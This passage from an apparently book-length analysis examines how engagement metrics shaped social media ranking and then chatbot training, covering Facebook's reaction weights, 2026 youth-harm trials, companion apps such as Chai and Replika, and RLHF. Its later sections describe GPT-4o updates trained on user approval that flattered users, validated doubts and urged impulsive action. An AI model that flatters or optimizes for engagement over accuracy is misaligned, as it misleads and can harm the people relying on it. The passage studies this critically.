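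The researchers focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which promoted posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share again. In tests, reducing this part cut the spread of false content. Facebook reduced it for civic and health information in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

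Facebook knew of an alternative and decided against launching it widely, which is the kind of evidence the cost-of-leaving test requires. But Stepanov recorded that Zuckerberg objected because the change might reduce engagement. She didn't mention the expense of rebuilding Facebook's systems or any contracts that stood in the way. Ordinary concern for the current business explains the decision without lock-in.

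By September 2020, Facebook had cut the weight of reactions from five points to between zero and two, *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports. Inverse's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a like* says that "angry" was worth zero, and "love" and "sad" were worth two likes each. According to the Washington Post, which first reported the change, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, explained that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed their benefits.

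### Do people want what engagement ranking shows them?

A company can defend engagement ranking by arguing that people engage with what they value. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested that claim on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the top posts from their personalized feed and, for comparison, the newest posts from the accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about posts from both sets.

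In the personalized feed, 62 percent of political posts expressed anger and 46 percent contained hostility to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent in the chronological feed. Users said the posts the algorithm chose made them feel worse about their political opponents. They didn't prefer its selection of political posts, though they slightly preferred its choices across all subjects.

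When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, anger and hostility decreased, but the feed may also have reinforced views that people already held, which would be a bias of its own. A chronological feed is also biased, because it favors accounts that post often. The study covers only volunteers on one network in one month.

Twitter published much of its ranking code the following month. The weights included 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Five years after Facebook's change, Twitter was counting a reply as much as 27 likes. A report of abuse counted for minus 369, so engagement ranking can also penalize posts that people object to, but only if they report them.

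### Paying people to leave

The economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow measured Facebook's effect on its users by paying some of them to stop using it. Before the November 2018 US elections, they recruited 2,743 users and asked how much each would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. They randomly chose some of those who would accept less than $102 to deactivate and kept the rest as a comparison group.

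Deactivating Facebook freed an average of an hour a day. People spent more time offline, including with family and friends, and didn't simply move to other social networks. They knew less about the news and held less polarized views on political issues. Their subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. After the four weeks, they used Facebook roughly a fifth less than the comparison group.

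The effect is small, but it is credible because users were randomly assigned to deactivate. In a much larger experiment around the 2020 election, with about 35,000 users, deactivation improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the ranking formula, because deactivation also removes friends' messages and event invitations. In a separate 2020 experiment with over 20,000 users on each network, researchers gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, but their political polarization didn't measurably change.

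Even if leaving makes people slightly happier, some may have asked for $100 to do it because they misjudge what is good for them, or use social media more than they intend to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in 2022 that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth investigated another reason, that leaving alone is worse than leaving together.

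In one experiment, over 1,000 college students put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. Users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed on. But they would pay $28 and $10 respectively to have everyone deactivate, including themselves. On these averages, a TikTok user is $59 better off on the app than alone outside it, and $28 worse off than if nobody used it. Being the only person left out therefore costs $87 (59 + 28). The app's popularity creates that cost, and a company that measures minutes of use will count the resulting use as demand.

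College students may feel this pressure more than other people, and a month without an app is different from a world in which it never existed. Still, the result weakens the argument that people must benefit from an app if they use it heavily. The situation resembles David's account of QWERTY, in which no typist could profitably switch keyboards alone.

Social media also has benefits. Facebook's users learned more of the news, and most of them valued the service at well above zero. Scientific American (2026) notes evidence that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on wellbeing than those who don't use it. This comparison can't establish cause, since sociable teenagers may be both happier and more likely to use social media, but correlations between heavy use and depression have the same weakness. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone made a similar point about politics in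 2021, saying that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social networks existed.

### The trials of 2026

In 2026 American juries and judges began to decide whether social networks were liable for designs that kept young people using them. The first test case, in Los Angeles, concerned Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snapchat settled with her before the trial, but Meta (called Facebook until 2021) and Google went before the jury.

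Zuckerberg testified on February 18. Good Morning America (2026) reported that Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, produced an email, which it dates to 2016, in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase time spent by 12 percent over three years. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta used to have such goals but said "we changed that." Lanier then showed jurors more recent "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026). If the number of ads per minute and the price per ad stayed the same, that increase would raise advertising revenue per user by 15 percent.

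Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people found Instagram valuable. He said that expecting people to use a valuable product more is different from giving a team the goal of making them use it more. Lanier asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted to it. Zuckerberg said this could be true but didn't apply to Instagram. The distinction between a milestone and a goal matters less than he suggested if staff know that managers are watching time spent. However, the milestones alone don't prove that engineers optimized for it.

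Former employees described the influence of advertising more directly. Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for nearly 15 years, said managers often framed growth goals as "maximizing engagement, opens per day, and time spent". Bansal (2026) notes in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* that she is suing Meta over alleged sex discrimination and retaliation. The law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that nobody disputed that Meta sought engagement. The plaintiff in the Los Angeles trial had to prove that Meta had addicted its users in a way the law recognizes, and that this had caused her injuries. Meta and Google blamed her injuries on other circumstances, including a harmful home environment since she was three.

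In March the jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and in failing to warn users. It awarded $6 million. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

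Also in March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. The penalty was $375 million, the maximum of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice, which brought the case. In August, a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered a $567 million fund to reduce the harm (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). The judge also ordered new safeguards, but they cover only children in New Mexico and have no deadline, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Meta said it would appeal.

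The largest case, against Meta, ended in a settlement. Four of the 29 states with claims against the company were the first to go to trial, in Oakland in August (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). On August 26 Meta announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general of states, territories and the District of Columbia. Court papers cap the settlement at $17.2 billion over ten years (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion (China Daily, *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit*, 2026). Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026).

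### Did penalties or subscriptions change the target?

According to Meta (2026), the settlement will by default limit anyone under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block their use from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift the two-hour limit. Teenagers will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. They will be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed that Meta's recommendation systems don't personalize. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits.

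Under these terms, Meta can still optimize for engagement, within limits. A teenager who used to scroll for three hours will have to stop at two, but Meta can still profit from raising another teenager's use from 40 minutes to 60. Teenagers will still get the personalized feed unless they or a parent change the setting, and Meta's list of terms includes no change to the weights used to rank posts in it. Adults' feeds will stay the same. Meta has six months from late August to make the changes, so their effects won't be clear until 2027.

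The direct cost to Meta's advertising business should be small. Zuckerberg testified that teenagers account for less than 1 percent of advertising revenue. They are worth more to Meta if they keep using its apps as adults. The payments average up to $1.8 billion a year, about 2 percent of Meta's revenue in 2020, and its revenue has grown a great deal since.

Meta will pay about 30 percent of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and each make a payment. If they do, Meta's default daily limit for teenagers will fall to one hour per app. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. Meta has an interest in making this argument, since it would like its competitors to bear the same costs, but the economic reasoning is plausible, because a network that alone limits teenagers' use loses time during which its rivals can sell advertising.

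Subscriptions have so far been a weaker test than penalties. When Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he said it would aim for "unregretted" user minutes, and he relaunched its paid subscription at $8 a month. The code that Twitter released in March 2023 still ranked posts by predicted likes, replies and other actions, so the new revenue hadn't replaced the engagement target. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts, by up to four when ranking them for people who followed those subscribers. Twitter advertised this boost, which otherwise resembled the favor to friendly companies that Brin and Page had imagined.

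Meta began selling ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in Europe in November 2023, in response to privacy law. A subscriber's extra minutes earn Meta no advertising revenue, so under the current-revenue explanation, Meta would rank content differently for subscribers if enough people paid. But advertising still supplies nearly all of Meta's revenue, and optimizing the ranking separately for a small group would cost money and bring in little.

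### Results on the four tests

Brin and Page built their search engine around the quality of results before Google sold an ad, so advertisers can't have been the source of that target. Facebook, by contrast, had sold advertising for more than a decade before it adopted the 2018 formula. But the same advertisers were also paying when it set goals for time spent, so, as at YouTube, the source of revenue doesn't explain why it chose one engagement metric over another.

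The evidence for a mechanism linking advertising to engagement-based ranking is strong for social media. Facebook's staff treated engagement as a sign of the health of the business, and its chief executive refused to launch a change that would greatly reduce it. Former employees have connected the metrics to advertising revenue. This evidence does not show that advertisers asked for comments or reshares in the way RCA asked Matsushita for a longer tape. Facebook's managers chose those measures because they expected them to keep users coming back.

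Feeds still rank posts by predicted actions, but this does little to support either the strong version or the current-revenue explanation, because advertisers also still pay for the feeds. Within that system, Facebook repeatedly changed the weights it gave to different actions, and cut the "angry" reaction from five points to zero in under three years. Testing the two explanations would require a large social network that had moved most of its revenue to subscriptions, and neither Meta nor Twitter had done that when it set the weights described here.

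It is much harder for users to leave a social network than for its engineers to change how it ranks posts. A student who leaves TikTok alone loses contact with everyone who stays, so people remain on a network they would rather see disappear, and its owner has less reason to fear losing them. Facebook could change a ranking weight whenever it chose, but it risked losing engagement that advertisers were paying for, and possibly users to competitors that hadn't made the same change.

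## The first paying uses of chatbots, 2017 to 2024: companions, subscriptions and code

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, were probably the first chatbot business to make a profit. But software developers, marketing writers and programmers, who each wanted something different, all began paying for language models at about the same time, so it is hard to say who paid first.

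### Who paid, and in what unit

The companion app Replika opened to the public in 2017. Its maker, Luka, offered basic chat for free and sold a subscription that cost about $70 a year in the early 2020s. Eugenia Kuyda, its founder and chief executive, said in a 2023 interview with the founder of Orchid, a genetic-testing company, that Replika was profitable and had earned over $30 million in 2022. Her statement is the only evidence of a profit. Fortune (2023) reported that 500,000 of Replika's 2 million active users paid. These figures are roughly consistent, since $30 million from 500,000 subscribers is $60 each.

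OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get an answer back. Developers pay by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a firm that estimates private companies' revenue, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $36 million in 2021 and $200 million in 2022. Some of that money came from the subscribers of companies such as Jasper, which used GPT-3 in a tool for writing marketing copy and reported about $45 million in revenue for 2021, its first year.

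In June 2022 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, started charging programmers $10 a month for Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2023 Microsoft was losing an average of more than $20 a month per user. OpenAI released ChatGPT for free in November 2022 and added a $20 monthly subscription, ChatGPT Plus, in February 2023.

| Product | Began charging | Price | Early revenue | Profit |
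|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | by 2020 | about $70 a year | over $30 million in 2022 | yes, according to its chief executive |
| OpenAI's API | 2020 | per token | $36 million run rate in 2021 | none reported |
| Jasper | 2021 | by subscription | about $45 million in 2021 | none reported |
| GitHub Copilot | 2022 | $10 a month | no figure published | reported loss in early 2023 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 2023 | $20 a month | part of OpenAI's $2 billion run rate in 2023 | none reported |
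| Character.AI | 2023 | $9.99 a month | about $30 million run rate in July 2025 | losses |

How a chatbot company charges matters because it has to pay for the computing time each answer uses. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged developers $30 per million tokens sent to the model and $60 per million tokens the model wrote. An exchange with 1,000 tokens in and 300 out therefore cost a developer 4.8 cents (3 cents for the input and 1.8 for the output), and OpenAI earned more with every message. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber paid $20 a month whether they sent 50 messages or 500. At developers' prices, $20 would have covered about 417 exchanges of that size, though OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower, so the fee could cover more. A flat fee gives a chatbot company some reason to prefer customers who renew but don't write much, as Netflix did when it mailed DVDs.

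Character.AI, where users talk to invented or borrowed characters, had far more heavy users than its income could support. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes press reports of a court declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams. He said the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Its subscription revenue peaked at $2.8 million a month, and its total revenue at $5.3 million. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* estimates that it had about 20 million monthly users. On those figures, the average user cost about 50 cents a month in computing in 2025 and brought in at most 27 cents.

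Character.AI added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, but it was still losing $8–9 million a month that August. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Lawsuits, including one from the family of a user who killed himself after talking to one of its chatbots, had added to its costs. But the company said its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The winning bid for its platform was a little over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and Disney bid another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of its technology.

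### Replika and OpenAI

According to The Decoder, Luka was one of OpenAI's first API customers, and Replika ran for a time on an adapted version of GPT-3. Artem Rodichev, Replika's head of AI at the time, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual exchanges were common (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025).

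Replika's use boomed during the pandemic, and in 2020 OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at the app more closely. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, users showed signs of dependence that worried the researchers. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, remembered distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies".

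Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees then argued in memos and on Slack about whether Replika should keep its access to the model. Krueger and others thought it too risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they liked. Krueger later said that training chatbots to keep people coming back had presented risks, and that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

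The two companies eventually stopped working together, and Replika moved to a model based on the older GPT-2. Luka said it wanted to add features faster and control the model better. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI's restrictions on sexual content may have been another reason.

In 2021 OpenAI changed its usage policy to forbid developers from using its tools for adult content. Replika was probably only one of the causes. Adler has described an internal crisis that year, when his team found that "an uncomfortable amount" of GPT-3's traffic was turning into sexual fantasies, according to GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*. OpenAI later planned to allow erotica for verified adults but dropped the plan in March 2026, leaving the ban in place, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*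 (2026).

OpenAI gave up a use that people had shown they would pay for, about a year after it began selling access to its models. It could do without that revenue because other customers were arriving quickly. Sacra estimates that its revenue run rate grew more than fivefold between 2021 and 2022. eBay was in a similar position when it gave up PayPal's gambling business.

Replika had much more trouble leaving the same business. It removed erotic roleplay in early February 2023, around the time Italy's data protection regulator ordered its developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a user named Butterworth, whose companion of three years, "Lily Rose", suddenly began rebuffing him. They were designated as married in the app. Some subscribers reported getting refunds. In late March, Replika restored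 the old behavior, but only for people who had joined before February 1.

This is the closest that any of these companies came to lock-in. Replika tried to change what it sold, but its existing customers' objections led it to reverse the change. Kuyda has said that some users still talk to the original version of Replika, despite far better language models, "to get that original feeling" (Orchid). But the people who objected in 2023 were also paying at the time, so current revenue would explain the reversal just as well as lock-in would.

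### Chai's experiment

Chai, a rival companion app, has published the most detailed account of a company tuning a chatbot directly for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wrote that the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot was how engaging and entertaining it is. They wrote that commercial companies often aim for retention as their overall metric. Because retention takes weeks to measure, they also used mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session.

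They started with GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. They then built a second, smaller model, called a *reward model*, to predict whether a user would find a reply engaging.

Training a reward model requires labeled examples, and paying people to label millions of replies would have been slow and expensive, so Irvine and colleagues took the labels from users' behavior. One rule counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. With a threshold of two, the first four replies in a conversation with six chatbot replies would be labeled 1 and the last two 0. Another rule gave 0 to any reply that the user asked the chatbot to regenerate, and 1 to the rest. The team used a dataset of 50 million partial conversations.

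For each message, GPT-J wrote four possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user only the highest-scoring one. The reward model didn't change GPT-J itself.

A reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether a conversation would continue made conversations 51 percent longer in A/B tests on Chai's users, compared with using no reward model. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain. Choosing among 16 replies instead of four made conversations another 14 percent longer but took four times as much computation, so the team stayed with four. The paper's headline gain of "up to 70%" is larger than any single comparison in its tables, though it roughly matches these two gains combined (1.51 × 1.14 ≈ 1.7).

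To measure retention, the team ran a 30-day test on new users, with smaller reward models that predicted three different things:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to a chatbot with no reward model. If 10 percent of its users were still active on day 30, a 30 percent gain would raise that to 13 percent.

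The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The model that predicted whether users would regenerate a reply barely lengthened conversations but improved retention about twice as much. The margins of error for these two retention results, about 4.5 percentage points either way, don't overlap. They do overlap for the second and third rows, so combining the two predictions may not have helped. Perhaps a confusing or provocative reply can keep someone typing without making them want to come back. A company that wanted subscribers to renew would have chosen badly by maximizing conversation length alone.

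Chai also asked users to rate 5 percent of replies from one to four stars. Reward models trained on these ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10 percent, and the one that aimed for four stars had no measurable effect. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how long users would keep talking, partly because 84 percent of ratings were four stars. The experiments showed that a small team could increase engagement substantially with cheap data, but none of them measured how users felt afterwards or how the app affected the rest of their lives.

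### What Chai did next

Chai kept the same target and improved its methods. In 2023 Irvine and colleagues described choosing among replies as a first step towards reinforcement learning, which uses the scores to train the chatbot itself. By June 2026 Chai had announced that reinforcement learning had raised day-30 retention by 4 percent and that it was testing newer models against engagement metrics, according to Simplify's *Chai Research*. The gain is much smaller than the 30 percent of 2023, but the two aren't comparable if the new model was compared with one that Chai had already tuned.

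In a press release that February, CHAI (2026) said its annual recurring revenue had grown from $20 million to $58 million during 2025. By July it was over $100 million, and the company had about 15 staff, according to a later release from CHAI (2026). The company didn't report a profit with these figures, and at about a billion messages a day its computing bill must be large. In the July release, it describes the app as "designed to be the most engaging social AI" and promises to protect customers' long-term wellbeing. Chai was waiting for Apple to review a new version, which its chief executive, William Beauchamp, believed was the safest yet.

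Replika claimed to have made the opposite choice. Kuyda told Fortune that because Replika earned its money from subscriptions, it didn't try to maximize engagement. She said it monitored whether users reported feeling happier or less lonely, and nudged them to go out and meet people. She called it "really dangerous" for competitors to focus only on keeping users in the app. Her reasoning is consistent with flat-fee pricing, since a subscriber who spends more time in the app doesn't pay a higher fee. However, Replika had an obvious interest in describing itself this way, and Kuyda's remarks are much weaker evidence of what its engineers optimized than Chai's experiments are for Chai.

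### How OpenAI began counting users

OpenAI didn't set out to sell a consumer product. Before ChatGPT, its researchers judged their work largely by whether a demonstration impressed people. Nick Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, joined in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track measures including hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT.

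Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time. He paraphrased the researchers' objection as "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?" The product team thought it mattered a great deal. In April 2025, OpenAI chose an update to its GPT-4o model that it soon had to withdraw because the update flattered users. By then, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

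In 2023 OpenAI was counting its users, which is different from training a model to attract them. Chai was already using engagement to decide which replies people saw. An OpenAI spokesperson has defended the attention to returning users by saying they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That argument is reasonable for a tool that people use for work but weaker for a companion, because a lonely person may come back every day whether or not it helps.

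### Several first customers

The first customers to make a chatbot business profitable were probably Replika's subscribers. If they count as the first payer, we should expect other companies to have copied a product built on attachment. OpenAI's first paying customers were developers, who wanted accurate answers at a low price per token, while ChatGPT's were subscribers, who can cancel any month. With this many candidates, someone could find a "first" payer to match almost any target that later prevailed. We can test whether the first payer fixes the later target only if we choose the payer before looking at the target, and it makes most sense to do this one company at a time.

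The strong version fits OpenAI poorly. Developers had been paying the company for more than two years when it began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and nothing in the record connects that metric to them. ChatGPT Plus is a more plausible source, but it launched in the same few months as the tracking, so the order test can't show whether one led to the other. Chai kept the same target from 2023 to 2026, but it also sold the same kind of product throughout, so the target's persistence favors neither explanation. Replika and Chai both sold companionship but described opposite targets, which suggests that the use alone doesn't determine the metric.

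OpenAI may have inherited the habit of counting daily and weekly users from older companies rather than developing it to suit its own first customers. As ChatGPT grew, OpenAI hired thousands of people, many of them from technology companies that try to keep users on a screen. This would fit the research on imprinting in which young firms were shaped by their parent firms rather than by conditions in their industry.

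## How user approval entered model training, 2022 to 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had gone ahead with the release because users in a trial liked the update. User approval can influence a model either as a score during training or as the result of a test that decides which version everybody gets.

### From example answers to a reward

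Developers usually begin post-training by teaching the language model to imitate example answers written by people or by other models. Imitation teaches it what an answer looks like, but not which of two plausible answers people prefer. To teach it that, developers collect comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. In the method that became standard in 2022, these raters were paid and followed written guidelines.

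Developers then train a reward model, as Chai did, but to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r. The usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters tend to favor answers that agree with the person asking, the reward model will therefore give those answers higher scores.

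The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal case, where an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward). The number β sets how strongly training favors high rewards.

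Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false belief 20 percent of the time and corrects it the other 80. If agreement scores one point higher than correction, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 40 percent, and β = 2 raises it to 65 percent. If agreement scores one point lower, training with β = 1 cuts the rate to 8 percent. Training can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into a large change in behavior, in either direction. The increase is small if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief.

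Companies combine several rewards in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the company's published rules for its models, and that users like. The developer gives each reward a weight, and the model's final behavior depends on those weights.

### Two routes for a commercial metric

Imagine that someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the developer's primary signal and 0.5 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.5 on the primary signal and 0.9 on approval. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

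honest: 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.5 × w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.3, meaning approval carries more than 3/7 (about 43 percent) of the weight.

| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | honesty |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | honesty |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.66 | honesty, barely |
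| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | flattery |

A developer can cross this threshold without deciding to. One team might add thumbs-up ratings at a weight of 0.25, and another might add a prediction of whether the user will write again, also at 0.25. If the flattering answer scores 0.9 on both measures and the honest one scores 0.5, the honest answer still ranks first after either addition alone, but the flattering answer ranks first after both.

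The other route is the A/B test, which can favor flattery even if the reward contains no commercial metric. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a model and tries each on a random group of users. The next day, the groups' return rates are 40.0, 40.3, 39.8 and 41.1 percent, and the developer releases the fourth version. The developer has selected for return visits without training the model to increase them. Repeated over many updates, this works like natural selection. A more accurate model may bring people back, but so may one that flatters them, ends every answer with another question, or hides uncertainty that might have led them to try a competitor.

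This selection is much weaker than training. A decision to release an update or hold it back carries one bit of information, and a choice among four versions carries two, whereas reinforcement learning uses scores for huge numbers of answers. One proponent of the argument conceded in late 2025 that A/B tests had probably not played a major part in shaping chatbots' behavior so far, but expected that to change, partly because OpenAI had bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, that September.

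But the effect may be larger than the concession suggests, because engineers also use A/B test results to choose later training methods. Meta, for example, adopted a new reinforcement learning method for its social chatbots after it produced more engagement than the old one in a test. OpenAI's engineers reportedly learned a similar lesson from GPT-4o's success.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices

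OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), the company shifted internally towards one-click feedback from users rather than professionals' evaluations of the chatbot's responses. The shift led to what one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump", a large increase in the number of people using ChatGPT each day.

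According to the Wall Street Journal, much of this feedback came from ChatGPT showing users two responses and asking which was better, millions of times a day. OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices, a method that people involved in the training said the company called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on LUPO showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing these preferences could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates because users liked GPT-4o so much.

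This account depends largely on unnamed sources. If it is right, training on users' choices made the model more popular but not much more capable, and engineers continued the practice because of that popularity.

### OpenAI's explanation of the April update

OpenAI published its explanation on May 2, 2025, a week after the release. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The same thing happens in the business-plan example as w rises, although OpenAI described this as an early assessment and didn't publish the weights.

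OpenAI could call the thumbs signal an addition even if it had already trained GPT-4o on comparisons, because the two kinds of data differ. In a comparison, someone picks the better of two responses, while a thumbs-up is a user's voluntary judgment of one response.

The update did well in OpenAI's usual evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The company said it uses such tests to track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, but models did not have to pass a test for it before release. The company chose to trust the users' positive response over the testers' doubts, and later described that as "the wrong call".

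The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What employees said about HH

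OpenAI employees told the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries that engineers had made many candidates for the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and objected. A member of the team said that it felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25. After the complaints began, OpenAI investigated and concluded that it had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

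The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI also didn't mention that users were more likely to return daily to HH, though its phrase "usage patterns" could cover this. The company had an interest in presenting the episode as a gap in its tests, and the unnamed employees may have had their own reasons for blaming the decision. In both accounts, OpenAI put users' measured reactions ahead of its experts' judgment.

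The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. It was one of the recent updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". An earlier version might have flattered people less, but OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's better performance in math, science and coding.

OpenAI couldn't restore the old personality without also losing the new skills, because both were part of the same model. This constraint lasted only a few months, until the company trained a less flattering replacement, GPT-5, which it released in August.

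OpenAI kept using users' choices as training data. Schechner and colleagues report that in early December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". By then he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects, and he was worried about competition from Google. His worry about a current competitor is enough to explain the decision without lock-in.

### Meta's experiments with hearts

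Meta has published the weights it used in a similar experiment on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model for the Meta AI chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, the heart that a user can attach to a response.

They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted retention. They compared people's first-day reactions with whether those people were still active in their second week. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up ratings. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return.

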